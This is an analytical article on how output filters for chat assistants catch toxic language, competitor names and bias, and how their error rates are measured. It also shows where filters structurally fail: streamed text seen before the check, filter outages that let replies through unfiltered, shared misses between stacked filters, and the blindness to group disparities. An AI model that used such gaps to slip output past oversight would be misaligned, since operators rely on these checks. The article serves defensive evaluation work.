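# Limits of output filters for toxic language, competitor names and bias in chat assistants

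## How an output filter works and how its errors are counted

An output filter is software that checks a chat assistant's replies before the user sees them or while the user is still reading. Vendors tend to call it a guardrail. The filter is separate from the language model, the program that writes the replies, so it can block or alter a reply without changing the model. The operator, which is the company or public body that deploys the assistant, decides what the filter looks for. Common uses include keeping out toxic language, competitors' names and biased statements.

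Every such filter lets through some replies that it should stop and stops some that it should let through. The number of each kind of error depends partly on the technique and partly on whether anyone can state precisely what the filter should catch.

### The path of one reply

*How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence of checks in the filters sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The filter first checks the user's message. If the message breaks a rule, the system discards whatever the model was producing and sends a fixed text that the operator chose. If the message passes, the filter checks the model's reply. A reply that passes reaches the user unmodified. If it fails, the user gets either the fixed text or the reply with its sensitive parts masked. For agents, which are assistants that can operate other software, Microsoft also checks what the assistant sends to a tool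 and what the tool sends back.

A filter that checks only the customer's message can miss a bad answer to an innocent question. A filter that checks only the reply lacks context. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "Sure, here is the recipe", which may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The HaloGuard filter therefore reads the question and reply together. However, a version trained on ordinary data had mostly learned to judge the question. In a test on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same question, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. The researchers had to train it further on 106,043 purpose-built replies to make it take the answer into account.

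Most assistants show a reply piece by piece as the model produces it, so it matters when the filter checks the text. AWS, in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, describes two modes. In the default mode, the filter holds back each piece until it has checked it, which adds some delay. In the other, the user sees each piece at once, and the filter cuts off the rest when it finds a problem. OpenAI, in *Streaming vs Blocking*, describes the same choice for its own filter library and warns that offending text may briefly appear with the faster option. OpenAI's online moderation classifier returns its scores only once the full reply exists, according to the company's current guide. An operator who streams replies will therefore have shown the text before the scores arrive, unless the operator's own code holds it back.

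Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* sorts the protections around an assistant into four layers: the model itself, the safety system around it, the operator's application, and the information that users receive. Training belongs to the first layer and makes some replies less likely. The system prompt belongs to the third layer and contains the operator's text, such as an instruction not to discuss other banks. The model reads it before the conversation starts and usually follows it. Unlike training and the system prompt, an output filter inspects the finished reply. If an assistant never names a competitor, an outside tester can't tell from this alone whether the filter blocked such replies or the model never produced them.

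### Four techniques

The simplest technique is to search the reply for strings of characters on a word list and report whether any match. In *Create your guardrail*, AWS offers exact matching for custom words and phrases and suggests competitor names as possible entries. *Validator OnFail Actions*, from the filter software maker Guardrails AI, gives a deliberately trivial example that looks for two swear words, one of them "damn", anywhere in the reply, even inside longer words. It would therefore reject "a damning report" but miss an insult made of ordinary words.

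A trained classifier works from examples instead of a list. People label many texts as acceptable or not, and the software learns which patterns of wording go with each label. It then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each of thirteen categories, along with yes-or-no flags. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks the text. In the sample configuration in NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration*, the toxic-language filter has a threshold of 0.5 and checks the text sentence by sentence.

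A word list is not well suited to competitor names because it cannot tell Apple the company from an apple at the start of a sentence. Named-entity recognition software uses the surrounding words to find the names of people, organisations and places in a text and label each by type. It does not identify which organisations are competitors, so a second step compares the organisations it finds with a list of competitors.

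The fourth technique is to have a second language model grade the reply. OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) gives an example in which an assistant may give general advice about pets but must not recommend breeds. The second model receives the reply, a description of the forbidden content and step-by-step grading instructions, and returns a score from 1 to 5. The code blocks any reply that scores 3 or more. The tutorial then tests a request for general advice for a new dog owner, which a code comment marks as one that should pass. The reply scores 3, and the customer gets an apology instead. Since the tutorial does not print the blocked reply, a reader cannot tell whether it named a breed or the second model scored it too high.

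In practice the second and fourth techniques have merged. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes filters based on language models as the dominant approach to safety classification, and developers have trained most of these models specially for labelling. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the older classifiers had a fixed set of categories and were not built for long conversations. Many of the newer ones also need retraining before they can handle a new category. One of the newer filters is Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it reads a written policy and the conversation, and returns "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", a category of harm, and a note on whether the assistant refused the request.

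Some filter models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and each word adds delay. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) proposes a filter that returns a single probability in one pass, arguing that the evidence of harm is usually in the reply itself. That assumption seems right for insults but less safe for irony or for stereotypes that the reader has to complete.

### What happens after a failed check

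Most filters only supply a signal, and the operator's code decides what to do with it. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block, partly because a filter can flag a good refusal for mentioning the harmful subject.

Blocking replaces the whole reply with a fixed message or nothing. Redaction removes only the offending part. In Guardrails AI's toy example, "damn you!" becomes "you!", which passes the check but is still impolite. The software can also tell the model which rule it broke, ask it to try again, and check the new attempt. This can give the user a real answer, but it takes longer and the new attempt may also fail.

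The mildest option is to record the failure and let the reply through. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this detect mode and recommends it for studying false alarms and misses before the filter goes live. Such records need careful handling. In AWS's system, for example, the blocked text appears in readable form in the model's logs if the operator has switched those logs on.

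### Why the three targets are different tasks

Whether a comment is toxic depends on its wording, its context and who is judging it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives a widely used definition of toxic language, which is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. (Perspective is a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, which is closing it at the end of 2026.) This definition depends on people's reactions, which vary. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that groups historically at risk of harassment, including LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to call a random online comment toxic. A filter's measured error rate therefore depends on who labelled the comments used to test it.

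Implicit hate is the hard part of filtering toxic language. It is hateful text that uses stereotype, irony or coded wording instead of slurs or open insults. It may contain no words on a filter's blocklist, and a classifier can catch it only if the training examples included something similar.

Competitor names are simpler in one respect, because whether a reply contains one is a matter of fact. But a filter can't identify a company as a rival from the text alone, so it needs a list. NVIDIA's sample configuration lists Apple, Google and Microsoft as competitors. A bank would have to replace those names with its own list and keep it current.

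Bias is the least settled of the three targets. Sometimes it lies in a single statement, such as a claim that members of some group make poor managers, which a filter can in principle recognise. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub*, a catalogue of 65 ready-made checks, includes one that looks for bias about age, gender, ethnicity or religion. The Qwen Team groups bias and stereotypes with insults, threats and defamation under "unethical acts", so a flag in that category does not show which of them the model found.

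Microsoft's classifier grades text in its "hate and fairness" category by severity. Stereotypes and prejudiced views count as "low", as does text that protects or speaks well of an identity group. If an operator blocks only text graded "medium" or higher, the stereotypes will get through without the classifier having made an error by its own rules.

Bias can also lie in a pattern across many replies. Suppose an assistant that drafts reference letters tends to praise men for talent and women for diligence. A careful reader would find nothing objectionable in any single letter. The difference, a group disparity, appears only when someone compares many letters. A filter that receives one reply at a time therefore cannot detect it, whatever its technique.

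A separate problem is that the filter itself may treat groups unequally. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that its classifier may react to the mere mention of a group. To reduce this, the company trained it on template sentences of the form "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a demographic group or an object such as "black blanket", and only the sentences about groups counted as hateful.

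### Counting the errors

In an invented example, human readers have judged 10 of 100 replies unacceptable and 90 acceptable. A classifier gives each reply a score, and the operator tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Unacceptable, flagged | Unacceptable, let through | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, let through | Recall | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
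| 0.3 | 9 | 1 | 27 | 63 | 90% | 10% | 30% | 25% | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 81 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 47% | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 88 | 50% | 50% | 2% | 71% | 0.59 |

Recall is the share of unacceptable replies that the filter flags. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags 8 of 10, so recall is 80% and the miss rate (or false negative rate) is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable replies that the filter flags, here 9 of 90. Some publications give its complement, specificity, the share of acceptable text that gets through.

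Precision is the share of flagged replies that are unacceptable. The filter flagged 17 replies, of which 8 were unacceptable, so its precision was 47%. Precision depends on how common unacceptable replies are, and in a live assistant they may be far rarer than one in ten. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and ranges from 0 to 1. Papers often multiply it by 100.

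Lowering the threshold catches more bad replies but also wrongly stops more acceptable ones. Going from 0.8 to 0.3 cuts misses from 5 to 1 and raises wrongly stopped replies from 2 to 27. OpenAI's 2023 tutorial describes the risks to a business as irritated customers if the filter stops too much and lasting harm if it stops too little. F1 does not help with this choice, because the table's two lower rows have the same F1 to two decimals even though one filter misses a fifth of the bad replies and the other misses half.

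The Qwen Team's results show how much a filter's setting can change its published score. Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", works much like a movable threshold. In strict mode the operator counts these cases as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. On ToxicChat, which contains real user messages, the largest version scores an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test set, the order reverses, with 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose. The same model can look mediocre or very good, depending on whether its setting matches the judgement of the people who labelled the test. The team's reported average of 90.0 for this version uses the better mode for each test set, a choice that an operator cannot make in advance for live traffic.

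Those figures are for user messages, and a filter can do better on questions than on answers. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, compared many filters on 7,232 user messages and no assistant replies, so its ranking is evidence about input filters. Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own filters were among those tested.

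Other scores do not depend on a chosen threshold. For its moderation service, OpenAI reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. The scores are 0.790 for hate, 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This measure is useful for comparing classifiers, but an operator cannot tell from it how many replies a filter would miss at a given threshold.

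Streaming adds two kinds of error that the table does not include. Lenin and colleagues point out that a filter may cut off a reply that would have turned out harmless, or correctly flag a harmful one only after the user has read it. Their own filter gives a new score after each token (a word or part of a word) and stops the reply if one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. They rejected rules that wait for a long run of high scores, which cannot catch a harmful answer of one or two words. Such rules still do well on the usual test sets because the harmful replies there are mostly long, so missing the short ones barely lowers the overall F1.

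Operators usually choose a named setting rather than a numeric threshold. *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists strengths from "none" to "high", where "high" blocks the most, including text that the classifier rates as harmful with only low confidence. At Microsoft, "high" blocks the least, because it stops only high-severity content and lets low and medium through, according to *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. Microsoft's current overview nevertheless labels that setting "most restrictive", so an operator who relies on the label will get the weakest filtering.

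Even a well-chosen threshold can become unsuitable when the provider changes the underlying model. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, and OpenAI warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the classifier.

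## Limits that follow from the design

Some limits of output filters follow from what a filter reads and when, so we can deduce them before running a test. The arguments for these limits vary in strength. Some are proofs, which hold for every filter of a given design, however good its classifier is. Others are calculations, which are exact only for the rates used. The rest are reasoned expectations, which measurements could overturn.

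### When toxic replies are rare

When toxic replies are rare, a filter can flag more acceptable replies than toxic ones. In an invented example, an assistant sends 100,000 replies, of which 1% are toxic, and its filter has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The filter catches 800 of the 1,000 toxic replies and misses 200. It also flags 3% of the 99,000 acceptable replies, which is 2,970. Only 800 of the 3,770 flagged replies are toxic, so the filter's precision is about 21%.

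The same filter gives very different results when the share of toxic replies changes.

| Toxic replies per 100,000 | Caught | Let through | Acceptable, flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 96% | 0.87 |
| 7,000 | 5,600 | 1,400 | 2,790 | 67% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 2,970 | 21% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 2,997 | 3% | 0.05 |

Published scores can overstate how well a filter will perform in use, because test sets usually contain a lot of bad text. According to Artificial Analysis, roughly 7% of the user messages in ToxicChat are toxic, and 200 of the 450 messages in the hand-written XSTest set are unsafe. A filter that scores an F1 of 0.73 on a set with 7% toxic text would, with the same error rates, score 0.34 in an assistant where the share is 1%.

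The table's weak point is that it holds recall and the false-alarm rate fixed. A modern model's own training probably prevents much of the crude abuse, so the toxic replies that still reach the filter may be subtler than those in a test set. If so, recall will probably be lower in live use than in the test, though this could be wrong for a particular assistant.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, a filter has a 46% chance of stopping at least one reply in a conversation with 20 acceptable replies, if the false alarms are independent. They probably aren't, because someone asking about discrimination at work will likely set off the filter far more often than someone asking about opening hours. A small number of users would therefore get most of the false alarms.

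The filter is still useful, because it reduces the share of toxic replies among those that reach users from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 480. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, however, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, and raising the threshold to reach that rate normally lowers recall.

### Adding another filter

Adding a second filter and blocking any reply that either one flags could catch all, some or none of the 200 misses. The result depends on how much the two filters' misses overlap, which their separate recall figures don't show. Suppose that both have a recall of 80%. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses too, the pair misses 20% of 20%, which is 4%, or 40 replies. If both miss the same 200 replies, the pair still misses 20%. If they never miss the same reply, the pair misses nothing.

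A second filter increases false alarms if either filter can block a reply. With independent errors, two filters that each wrongly flag 3% of good replies together flag 5.9%, or about 5,850 replies, and precision drops from 21% to 14%. If the operator blocked a reply only when both filters flagged it, precision would rise to 88%, but the pair would miss 36% of the toxic replies.

Filters that learned from similar examples will probably fail on similar texts. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for filters that check the actions of AI agents, such as a command to delete a database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that they should have blocked. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and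 one of those judges both missed 1.3%, which is close to what independence predicts.

Combining different techniques therefore looks more promising than using the same one twice. However, better scores for one layer do not guarantee a better stack. When Yang added rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, the stack still missed everything it had missed before.

Filters can also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between Yang's judges, depending on the method of calculation.

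The good result for rules plus a judge probably does not carry over to toxic language. A dangerous command often contains a telltale string, but implicit hate lacks telltale words. If a word list misses every implicitly hateful reply, adding it to a classifier will not help catch those replies, even if the combination works well on open insults.

There is also some evidence that word lists and filter models flag some of the same texts. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared the verdicts of three filter models with those of a word blocklist and found kappa values from 0.25 to 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But two filters also agree when both are right, so these values do not show how many misses they share.

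### Replies that depend on the question

Whether a reply is harmful can depend on the question it answers. "Yes, in most cases" is fine if a customer has asked whether the shops open on Sundays, but hateful if the question was whether immigrants are criminals. A filter that reads only the reply cannot tell these cases apart, so it will either block the good answer or let the hateful one through.

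This proof holds for any reply-only filter, whether it is a word list or the most capable language model. It does not show how often a reply's meaning depends on the question. Long answers usually repeat enough of the question to make their meaning clear, so the problem should mostly affect short ones. If 99 in 100 uses of a phrase are innocent, the sensible course for a reply-only filter is to allow the phrase and miss the one use that is not.

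Giving the filter the question as well as the answer removes this obstacle, but the filter may then classify the question instead, as Lenin and colleagues found with their own filter. For example, it could flag a polite refusal to answer a vile question.

Sometimes a filter needs more than the user's latest message to judge a reply. "She should stay at home" is ordinary advice about a colleague with flu but a sexist remark about a woman seeking promotion. If the user's latest message was only "What do you think she should do?", only earlier messages show which meaning applies. By the same proof, a filter that does not receive the message on which the meaning depends cannot tell the two apart.

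### Text on screen before the check ends

When a reply is streamed, a filter may have to judge text before the model has written the context needed to interpret it. Suppose a reply begins "Women make poor managers". The model may continue with "is a stereotype, and you should ignore it" or with "so promote one of the men". A filter that must release or block the first four words before the model writes the next ones cannot distinguish these two replies. It can do so only by holding the text back for longer.

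A reply can also start harmlessly and become unsafe later. Lenin and colleagues found that their filter made errors on replies that first refuse a request and then comply with it. In their corrective training data, they gave about half of the unsafe replies a safe opening, such as a caveat or a refusal. They chose that share when designing the data, so it is not an estimate of how often live assistants write such replies.

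Like AWS, Microsoft lets operators choose between a default mode that checks text before releasing it and a faster, asynchronous mode that shows it at once. In the asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text (*Content streaming*). That is roughly 170 English words, so users can see all of a short or medium-length reply before the warning arrives.

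Microsoft recommends the default mode for cases such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal developer tools and creative writing, if the operator's own code can remove text already on display. The user may have read the text before the code removes it.

All customers can now select the faster mode, which an older Microsoft page, *Content filtering*, offered as a preview only to customers the company had approved for modified filtering. Operators may want to select it when replies arrive slowly and in big chunks. For that problem, AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for programmers, passes on a tip from users to switch the filter to asynchronous.

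Other services draw the line in different places:

- AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets the filter for agents to run every 50 characters by default, or about every eight words. A longer interval means larger chunks and fewer checks.
- In AWS's asynchronous mode, according to AWS, the filter cannot mask sensitive information.
- Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, for software that passes messages between an application and a model, lets the operator set how many tokens to collect before each check. By default it checks only the user's messages, so an operator who leaves that setting alone has no output filter from it.
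- LangDB's *Guardrails* lists checks for toxicity and competitor names but states that none of its guardrails work on streamed replies.

A log from Guardrails AI records a competitor check on a streamed reply about the iPhone. The software logged a "pass" for each fragment, including the word "Apple", while it was still only collecting fragments. The log shows validated text only at the full stop, when the software checked the whole sentence in about 0.4 seconds. Counting the "pass" entries would therefore greatly overestimate the number of checks.

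A filter can also fail to run. According to Microsoft's older page, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the reply goes out unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. The operator's code has to look for that message. Testing the classifier's accuracy would not reveal these misses.

### Differences between groups of users

No filter can detect a group disparity by reading one reply at a time. For example, suppose two assistants each give salary advice to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, using only two harmless replies: "Ask for a salary at the top of the range" and "Ask whether the hours are flexible". The even-handed assistant gives each reply to men and women at the same rate, and the skewed assistant does not.

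| Assistant | Men told to ask for top salary | Men told to ask about hours | Women told to ask for top salary | Women told to ask about hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Skewed | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |

If the same filter checks both assistants' replies one at a time, without the user's message and with no memory of earlier replies, its decision depends only on the words of the reply. It therefore treats the advice about salary the same way for both assistants, and does the same with the advice about hours. It also blocks the same number of replies from each, since each assistant sends each reply 1,000 times. No filter of this design can stop the skewed assistant without equally stopping the even-handed one.

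The proof works for any technique, for any number of different replies, and for filters whose verdicts are partly random. It assumes that the reply itself does not reveal the user's group. A reply such as "As a woman, you should ask about hours" does reveal it, and a filter could detect that. The example resembles real behaviour, since Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, found lower salary targets for women and different negotiating priorities that looked benign individually.

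*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) makes the same point about computer systems in general. Many requirements concern how several runs of a system relate to each other, so checking a single run cannot show whether the system meets them.

If the filter can also read the user's message, it may be able to infer the user's group from a name or pronoun. It could then detect that a woman received advice about flexible hours, but a single case doesn't prove bias, because the even-handed assistant also gives that advice to 500 women. A rule against giving women this advice would flag 800 replies from the skewed assistant and 500 from the even-handed one. It would also create a new disparity by denying women a useful suggestion that men still receive.

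A log of replies alone does not help in this example, because both assistants produce the same totals. If the log also records each user's group, the gap between 800 and 200 is obvious. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents software that follows a long sequence of decisions, such as a bank's loans to two groups, and estimates after each decision how unequal the treatment has been. The paper proves that the estimate's margin of error shrinks as the sequence grows. *FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that issues a warning as soon as a stream of decisions breaks a chosen fairness condition.

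Detecting a smaller gap in advice between groups of users requires a longer log. If about half of all users receive a piece of advice, the usual statistical formula gives the measured gap a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 100 users per group and about 4 points with 1,000. Detecting a gap of 2 points takes roughly 5,000 users per group. The operator must also know each user's group, which many don't, and someone must sort free-text replies into kinds of advice before a program can count them.

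A log of replies may show a gap between those sent to men and those sent to women without showing its cause, since the two groups may have asked for different things. The pattern also emerges only after the replies have been sent. A log is useful for auditing and correcting an assistant, but not for deciding which new replies a filter should block.

The operator's software could get a counterfactual reply by sending the same message to the model again with only the name changed, then compare the two replies. This removes the objection that the users had asked for different things. But both assistants vary their replies, so one comparison is weak evidence. The even-handed assistant would tell the man to ask for money and the woman to ask about hours in 25% of such pairs, and the skewed assistant would do so in 64%. The difference would be easy to see over 100 pairs.

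Each comparison requires the assistant to generate at least one extra reply. The method also suits single questions better than conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) points out that one cannot replay a whole chat under another name, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next. When two replies differ, the comparison does not show which one the operator should send.

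### Why impossibility theorems do not give a miss rate

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that for some rules, no program can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering can require an infeasible amount of computation.

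These proofs do not show how often a filter misses a toxic reply. The theorem by Amer and colleagues implies that, under such a rule, any filter errs on infinitely many possible texts, but not that an assistant ever writes one of them. The researchers state that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error. It also assumes that the model can produce texts of any length. If replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a perfect filter exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it.

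Ball and colleagues show that efficient filtering fails for some models and some kinds of harm. They do not show that it fails for an ordinary customer-service assistant or an ordinary insult. Both theorems are compatible with a filter that misses anywhere from one toxic reply in a thousand to half of them.

Amer and colleagues note that a program can enforce a fixed list of banned phrases exactly. However, exact enforcement doesn't guarantee that the filter blocks everything the operator meant to ban. If a competitor changes its name and nobody updates the list, the filter will let the new name through.

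## Documentation and vendor tests of competitor-name filters

Makers of competitor-name filters have added checks to catch names missing from the operator's list, and most public information about these checks comes from the makers. Their documentation and sample code show how a filter should behave, but occasionally contain mistakes and rarely give error rates. Guardrails AI published error rates in a 2025 accuracy test, but the company was testing its own product against those of Google and Microsoft.

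### Three steps in a row

Guardrails AI teaches developers to build a competitor filter in three steps. The filter starts with a word search and runs the other two steps only if the search finds nothing. The practice example is an assistant for a pizzeria, Alfredo's Pizza Cafe, whose main rival is Pizza by Alfredo.

The first check searches the reply for each name on the operator's list and fails the reply if any name appears. The search misses any spelling not on the list and doesn't consider meaning. If it ignores capitalization, it will find the rival's name in "We bake every pizza by Alfredo's original recipe".

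When the search finds nothing, named-entity recognition software extracts the names in the reply. The sample code keeps every extracted name, even those not labelled as organisations. That is sensible for a rival such as Pizza by Alfredo, which the software could easily label as a person. However, the last check then also receives the names of real people and places, and it never receives names the software misses.

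The last check uses embeddings to compare each extracted name with the listed competitors. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that related texts get similar numbers. A common measure of closeness between embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, a · b ÷ (|a| × |b|), which is 1 when both point in the same direction. The reply fails if any name scores above a threshold. This is meant to catch names like "JPMC" when only "JPMorgan" is on the list.

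That is plausible for a large bank, because both names probably appear in similar texts in the model's training data. It is much less likely for the initials of a local pizzeria. The check can also produce false alarms. The two pizzerias' names share the words "pizza" and "Alfredo" and describe the same kind of business, so their embeddings are probably close. A threshold low enough to catch a loose variant such as "Alfredo Pizza" might also flag the operator's own name. The operator could exempt its own name, but would then need a second list for variants of that name.

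A reply fails if either the word search or the embedding comparison finds a competitor, so the later steps can only add to what the word search flags. They raise recall and false alarms together, as happens when an operator runs two filters and lets either one block a reply. Entity recognition never runs once the word search has found a match, so it can't undo the flag on the sentence about Alfredo's recipe.

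In the demonstration, a customer planning a large order asks for as much description as possible of why to choose Alfredo's Pizza Cafe over Pizza by Alfredo, and then asks for the opposite case. *safe and reliable ai via guardrails* (cbarkinozer, 2024) reproduces the message. Without a filter, the assistant gave reasons to pick Alfredo's. With Guardrails AI's ready-made competitor filter, the reply failed the check because it contained "Pizza by Alfredo". A plain word search would also have found that name, so the demonstration gives no evidence that the filter's two later steps work. The filter also blocked the answer to a question that the unfiltered assistant had answered in the operator's favour.

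### A bank's list with a missing comma

Guardrails AI's *Check if a competitor is named* runs the ready-made filter CompetitorCheck on a paragraph that names Acorns, Citigroup, HSBC, JP Morgan and Santander ten times in total. The filter replaces six of the names with "[COMPETITOR]" but leaves in two mentions each of HSBC and Santander, because neither is on its list of competitors. The filter applied its list correctly, but a bank that competes with both would count those four mentions as misses.

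The list contains 17 names for eight companies. One line reads `"Chase" "M1 Finance",` with no comma between the two names. Python joins adjacent strings, so the program stores them as a single entry, "ChaseM1 Finance", which no reply will contain. "JP Morgan Chase" is a separate entry, but a reply that calls the bank just "Chase" would match no entry.

Python gives no error for this, and the test paragraph mentions neither name, so the output looks fine. An operator could find such slips by keeping a separate list of the names, running each one through the filter, and checking that the filter flags it.

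In the printed output, the filter removes only competitors' names, although the page also states that it removes whole sentences that name a competitor. Readers still learn that "[COMPETITOR], a fintech innovator" has transformed saving with a user-friendly app, and anyone who knows the market could guess the company. The product's own page, Guardrails AI's *Competitor Check*, correctly describes the filter as filtering out the names.

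The last sentence of the paragraph originally praises all five companies for redefining finance. After the repair, it names only HSBC and Santander, so it reads as an advertisement for the two competitors that the operator left off the list.

The software marks the repaired text as having passed validation, so an operator who counted failures by that mark alone would record none here, even though the filter had changed six names.

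### Why no list is complete

Even with the missing comma restored, the bank's list would lack "JPMorgan" on its own, "J.P. Morgan" with full stops, and "JPMC". Guardrails AI tells operators to include all common variations of each name. In *Ban Competitors Scanner*, the documentation for a similar filter in the LLM Guard software library, Protect AI also recommends including subsidiaries and associated brands. A list that followed both recommendations would still have several kinds of gaps.

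| Gap in the list | Example | What might close it |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | "JPMC" for JPMorgan Chase | More entries, or embeddings if the company is well known |
| Misspelling | "Samsnug" for Samsung | A search that tolerates small differences |
| Subsidiary | Instagram, which belongs to Meta | A record of who owns whom |
| Product name | "iPhone" without "Apple" | A list of products |
| New entrant | A company founded last month | Frequent updates |
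| Merger or new name | Facebook, the company, became Meta in 2021 | Frequent updates |
| Another language | 苹果, the Chinese name for Apple | Entries in each language the assistant uses |
| Description | "the phone maker with the bitten-fruit logo" | A filter model that works from meaning |
| Rival and partner | Two banks that compete for mortgages but share cash machines | A rule that depends on the subject |

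Improving the list narrows most of these gaps, but it doesn't help when a text describes a competitor without naming it, because a word search or entity recognition has no name to find. It also doesn't help when a company is both a rival and a partner. If the bank bans its partner's name, the assistant can't tell customers where to withdraw cash, but if the bank allows the name, the assistant may recommend the partner's mortgages.

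Default competitor lists need replacing, as do the names in NVIDIA's sample configuration. For example, the blocklist from LangWatch, a company that offers checks for AI applications, comes with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already entered.

### Names that are ordinary words

A longer list also produces more false alarms, because many company names are ordinary words. The bank's list includes Acorns, Fidelity and Stash, and was meant to include Chase. If someone restored the list's missing comma, a search that ignores capitals would find both Stash and Chase in the invented advice "Stash a little money each month and chase any late refunds", which names no company. The correction would catch real mentions of Chase but also create false ones.

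The *Competitor Check* page gives two examples with Apple on the list. The proverb "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" passes, and a sentence about Apple releasing an iPhone fails. A case-sensitive word search would give the same results, because "apple" is lowercase in the first sentence and capitalized in the second. "Apple pie is back on the menu" would have been a better test, because the capitalized word there refers to the fruit.

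LLM Guard's filter runs its checks in the opposite order to the pizzeria's cascade. It first identifies the organisations in a reply, then compares them with the list, so it acts only on words that pass both checks. It should therefore ignore the verb "stash", but it misses a competitor whenever entity recognition overlooks the name, even if that exact name is on the list.

Protect AI says the filter's accuracy depends heavily on its entity recognition and on how complete the competitor list is. It also warns that the filter may not fully account for the context of a name and may therefore remove too much. Better entity recognition would not fix this, because a correctly identified competitor can appear in a sentence the customer needs, such as "You can transfer your balance from Citi".

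Protect AI's published benchmark for this filter measures only speed. A check takes an average of 719 milliseconds on an ordinary server and 123 milliseconds on one with a graphics processor. Operators can learn from the page where errors are likely, but it gives no error rates.

### The vendor's accuracy test

Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) announced a comparison of more than 20 filters in six areas, including "competitor presence". The results page, Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, shows that this test covered mentions of rival companies, but the announcement instead describes the area as preventing unauthorised use of proprietary data and models.

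The company's own filter had a recall of 0.820 and an F1 of 0.665. Google's and Microsoft's tools missed more than half of the mentions but wrongly flagged fewer than one in 2,000 items without a mention.

Recall and F1 together determine precision if both come from the same threshold. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1), which here is 0.546 ÷ 0.975, or about 56%. For every 100 real mentions, the filter would catch 82, miss 18 and raise about 65 false alarms.

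According to the results page, this filter significantly outperforms the other two. Its recall is at least 32 percentage points higher, but its lead on F1 could be tiny, because a tool that caught just under half of the mentions with no false alarms would have an F1 score just under 0.667.

Guardrails AI argues that missing a competitor's name is usually worse than an extra manual review. By the figures above, its filter raises about two false alarms for each mention that it catches and the others miss, or fewer if their recall was very low. A marketing department that checks its copy before publication might accept that. A live assistant normally has no reviewer, so each false alarm blocks or alters a customer's answer. As with toxic replies, precision falls when mentions are rarer. If mentions were a tenth as common relative to clean text as they were in the test, precision would be about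 11%.

The meaning of the 56% also depends on what the test counted. Guardrails AI's published competitor dataset contains 588 rows. If each row counted as one text, a single false alarm would leave at most 99.83% of the clean texts unflagged. The page reports more than 99.95% for Google and Microsoft, so either those tools raised no false alarms or the test counted something smaller than a row, such as a word or a name. In the second case, the 56% is not the share of blocked replies that should have been blocked, because one blocked reply can contain several flagged words or names.

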